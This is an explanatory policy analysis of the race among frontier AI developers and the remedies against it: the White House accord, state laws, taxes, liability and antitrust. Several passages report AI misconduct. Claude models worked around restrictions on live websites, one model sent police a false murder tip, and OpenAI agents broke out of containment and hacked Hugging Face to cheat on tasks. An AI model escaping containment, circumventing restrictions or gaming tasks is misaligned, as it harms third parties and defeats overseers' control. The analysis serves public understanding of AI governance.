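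Anthropic's legal structure gives it some room to put safety ahead of profit. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the directors. The founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so impatient investors can't easily force a change. Employees may exert more pressure than investors. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns investors that staff may leave if they come to believe it isn't living up to its safety mission. Losing researchers to a rival would make it fall behind its competitors.

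### Models held back

Developers sometimes give up sales for safety. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was unusually good at hacking. Selected organisations could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. About two months later, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

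This was a real safety margin, since other customers would have paid for the model during those two months. But the company could afford to lose those sales relatively easily, because its revenue was growing quickly and it had too few computers to serve everyone. The restriction also applied only to outsiders. A model that customers can't use may still help its developer build the next one, so holding back a release doesn't necessarily slow the race.

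Enforcing rules on customers is also expensive. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found breaking its usage policies, according to Nolan. That would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33.2 billion in revenue from the first nine months. A company that looked less carefully would lose fewer customers, as did the garages that passed polluting cars.

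In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one model had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who complained that the company took two months to detect and report it. Cutting off the internet makes tests less realistic and may slow development, but Anthropic did so only after the harm had occurred. The slow detection suggests that its monitoring had lagged behind what its models could do.

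Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some of them think researchers can fix this, and others want training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

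These opinions are anonymous and concern models that outsiders can't examine, but the people who hold them know the models best and have a financial interest in their release. Other evidence supports them. Mills reports that newer models reveal less about how they reach their answers, and that so many AI agents are at work that it is hard to check them all. Kaplan himself cites uncertainty about whether AI will do what people intend as a reason not to let it improve itself without human oversight.

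So although spending on safety has grown, it has probably fallen behind the danger. Rivalry can explain why the companies didn't slow down to let safety catch up, but it only partly explains the gap. Researchers still don't know how to make such models reliably controllable, and a developer with no competitors and a much larger safety budget would face the same difficulty, though with more time to work on it.

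## Rules and agreements that bind every AI developer

When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, it argued that less careful developers would carry on regardless. In Gan's main scenario, three racing developers together create a 75% chance of catastrophe, equivalent to a separate 37% chance from each. If one stops completely and the others change nothing, the chance falls only to 60%. If one instead cuts capability research from 50% of its computing power to 10%, the chance falls to 68%, allowing for its rivals' reactions, compared with 52% if a rule makes all three do so.

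Rivals may respond to one developer's restraint by speeding up. The restraint improves their chances of winning, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe and a reason to be careful. But when several developers compete, it also brings each rival closer to an even chance of winning, where an extra month's lead matters most. Gan shows that when one of N similar developers slows slightly, the others also slow if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business each would keep without winning, and speed up if it is worth less. With two developers, the prize always exceeds this threshold. With three, it must be worth more than three times that business, and with five, more than fifteen times.

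A rule that binds every developer doesn't provoke this reaction, because everyone's odds stay the same. But each developer could improve its own odds by secretly breaking the rule, so somebody has to detect and punish cheating.

### The call to pace the frontier

In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the incident alarmed many researchers. In mid-September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slowing the improvement of the best models. Within a day the heads of OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, had agreed.

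Amodei asked for slower progress rather than a halt. Martin, a former US Treasury official, says many people in the industry expect somebody to build any technology that can be built, which would make an indefinite pause impractical. They hope a slower pace will give safeguards time to catch up.

Each company still wants assurance that the others won't take advantage if it slows down. Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI shares fell in the days after the essay appeared.

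The same leaders had already asked for regulation in July, when Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, each published a plan. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that they agreed on independent testing and a body led by the United States, but disagreed about the government's role. A standards body like the one Hassabis proposed could give every developer the same tests, so none would fall behind the others by taking them. Whether the body slowed the race would depend on its power to hold back a model that failed.

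### Objections to a joint slowdown

Critics warn that a slowdown would let China catch up. Gan's scenario leaves China out, but it suggests how much a short delay could improve safety. If all three developers halve their research share to 25%, they finish about four months later and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%. A 12-month delay lowers it to 47%, achieving about two fifths of the reduction from the best common rule, which takes 51 months longer than racing.

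American developers could therefore become somewhat safer by giving up part of their lead. But once the lead was gone, a Chinese developer would reach the dangerous stage first, with whatever precautions it chose. A long slowdown would need China's agreement, and talks between the two governments haven't produced any limit on the speed of AI development. Team Human, a campaign described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), is demanding an international agreement of this kind.

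A slowdown would also benefit the leading company. A limit on research could make it harder for newcomers to catch up, just as the ban on broadcast cigarette advertising protected the leading brands. Regulators could exempt small developers, but then a newcomer with rich investors could overtake everyone else.

Others see the calls for restraint as commercial strategy. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to shape regulation in its favour. Altman said after Amodei's essay that OpenAI would delay its share sale because of safety concerns. But the company was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), so the delay may have cost it little.

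The fall in AI shares counts against this suspicion, since it suggests that investors expected a slowdown to reduce profits. A rule can also work when its supporters have selfish motives, as when hockey players vote for helmets to protect their own heads. The companies' interests matter more when they write the details of a rule, because they could choose limits that bind their rivals more tightly than themselves.

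### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Hiscott and Hendrycks explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Nvidia sells chips to the other companies, so it profits from their competition much as the toolmaker did in the Tullock contest.

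The one-page text asks each company for four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

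The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Amodei called the accord "a start". It contains no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI, and says only that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers by breaking public promises, which might give some of the commitments legal force. But Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

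Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before from speeding up. This follows almost directly from the accord's text, which doesn't mention speed. But audits could reduce the danger at a given speed. In Gan's model, if audits doubled the productivity of safety research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 32% at the old pace. Developers would respond by putting 95% of their computing power into capability research, which would raise the chance to 44%. Nobody knows whether audits could improve safety research that much.

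Events at OpenAI suggest that auditors would find problems to correct. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that the company's executives had disregarded internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball's summary of that report, the executives called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. Directors or outside auditors who saw the warnings might have insisted on those checks. However, the accord doesn't empower an auditor to stop a test or a release, and it doesn't require companies to publish the results, so executives could also disregard an auditor's warnings.

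Developers continue to make voluntary commitments. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies agreed to ten principles for responsible development after King Charles III invited them to talks at Dumfries House in Scotland. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes their aim as a "human-centred approach" to AI. Principles this broad are unlikely to make a developer give up a lead over its competitors.

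### State laws

Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, but three states have turned some of the industry's promises into legal duties. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main requirements for large developers.

| Law | In force | Disclosure | Independent audit | Minimum level of safety | Effect on the payoff from being first |
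|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Safety framework, and incident reports within 15 days | No | No, but developers must follow their own frameworks | Very small |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | No | No | Very small |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two | Every year from 2028 | No | Small |

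Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its published safety framework. That gives voluntary promises some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why. The law was in force when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause in February 2026, and it didn't prevent the change.

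New York came closer to setting a minimum level of safety. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. The ban would have changed the race, because a developer that finished first with a dangerous model couldn't have sold it, though it might still have used the model internally to build the next one.

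The remaining duties barely affect the payoff from being first. A company has to write a framework and pay an auditor whether it develops AI quickly or slowly, so these costs give it no reason to slow down. The fines are also tiny. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Disclosure can still help indirectly. Regulators can use incident reports to see where stricter rules are needed, and courts can use audits as evidence of whether a company was careless. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California applies its law to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. But New York's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they may not cover a well-funded start-up with nothing to sell.

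### Taxes and liability

Frank's remedy for wasteful competition is a tax, and the Tullock contest shows how one might work for AI. Two rivals each spend 25 to compete for a prize of 100, whatever a unit of effort costs. If a tax doubles that cost, each still spends 25, but half of it goes to the state. Each rival then puts in half as much effort, with the same chance of winning and the same expected profit as before.

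A tax on racing doesn't by itself increase spending on safety. In the earlier model where two rivals each divide a budget of 100, a 50% tax on the rank good reduces the amount each buys from 75 to 50 and raises 25 from each, but each rival's safety spending stays at 25. The state could bring total safety spending to the joint optimum of 50 per rival by spending the revenue on safety, if the rivals didn't then cut their own contributions.

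Such a tax on AI developers would have to cover computing for capability research but exempt computing that serves customers or improves safety. All three uses run on the same chips, so inspectors would need reliable records of what each computing job was for. Developers would have a reason to describe capability research as something else to avoid the tax.

Liability addresses the hazard externality by making developers pay for harm to other people. Gan found that this externality accounts for more of the problem when AI is less dangerous, so liability is relatively more useful then. But liability deters a company less if the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

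Courts are beginning to test whether developers are liable for what their AI does autonomously. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, in which the plaintiffs argue that the company can't excuse itself by saying its AI acted autonomously. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and says it is unclear which laws apply. A cautious company may fear uncertain liability more than a reckless one does. Lawsuits can also take years, and a developer may have won or lost its market before one is decided.

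### Fewer developers, a public project and shared findings

A government could reduce the number of competitors by allowing mergers or licensing only a few developers. In Gan's scenario, each developer puts 11% of its computing power into capability research when two are racing, 50% when three are, and 95% when four or five are. But Gan assumes that each developer keeps the same number of chips. A merger would pool the companies' chips and researchers, and the combined company might advance faster than either could alone. Customers would also have less choice, and the remaining developers would gain a great deal of political power.

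A single public project that put safety first could remove the commercial prize, but its managers might still race against another country. The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany wasn't close to a bomb, but only one scientist, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, left the project for that reason. If private companies kept developing AI, a public project would also add a competitor to the race.

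Sharing findings would leave the companies independent but prevent any one from keeping a lead. A government would probably have to force them to publish everything at once, as they do in Gan's model, because each would like to read its rivals' findings while hiding its own. To keep the findings from foreign developers, the companies would have to share them only with one another and protect them well.

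Developers could more easily share only their safety findings, much as the United States publicised the idea of locks for nuclear weapons. This wouldn't take away anyone's lead in capability and could make every developer's models safer, although each might leave the research to the others.

### Competition law

Companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. American law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, and an agreement to delay better AI models could look like such a limit. The accord's regular meetings on standards may also raise antitrust concerns, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, which Gan cites.

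Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the country's largest carmakers of conspiring since the 1950s to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution. The companies had agreed to share their patents on such equipment, so none could gain an advantage by inventing a better device. They settled the case without admitting wrongdoing. If the accusation was right, sharing removed the reward for being first, as it does in Gan's model, but here it slowed research that would have protected the public.

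AI developers might get more favourable treatment, because the Justice Department weighs the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standards against the harm to competition instead of treating them as automatically illegal. Gan would distinguish agreements on safety or the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. Companies that meet to discuss the pace of AI development can easily discuss prices too.

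A law that limited every developer would avoid much of this difficulty. Companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring, and American law generally allows competitors to lobby together for one. The government could also enforce the limit against a developer that never agreed to it.

### Effort that escapes a limit

Limiting one form of competition can also shift it to another. Cigarette companies moved their advertising from television to print, and navies built cruisers when a treaty limited battleships. If a law limited only the release of new models, AI developers could still use them internally to speed up research. If it limited the size of a single training run, they could spend more on better algorithms or let their models reason for longer.

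A limit on the share of computing power that goes to research would cover more of these alternatives, but it would weaken as developers bought more chips. In Gan's scenario, computing power grows so fast that a developer cut from 50% to 25% would have as much for research after six months as it had before the cut. A limit on the amount of research computing would hold the developer back for longer, although better algorithms would let it do more with that amount.

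How much this matters depends on how good the substitute is. Better algorithms can probably replace larger training runs much more fully than cruisers could replace battleships. But finding better algorithms also takes computing power, so a limit on all capability research would slow that work too. The companies could use the spare chips to serve more customers.
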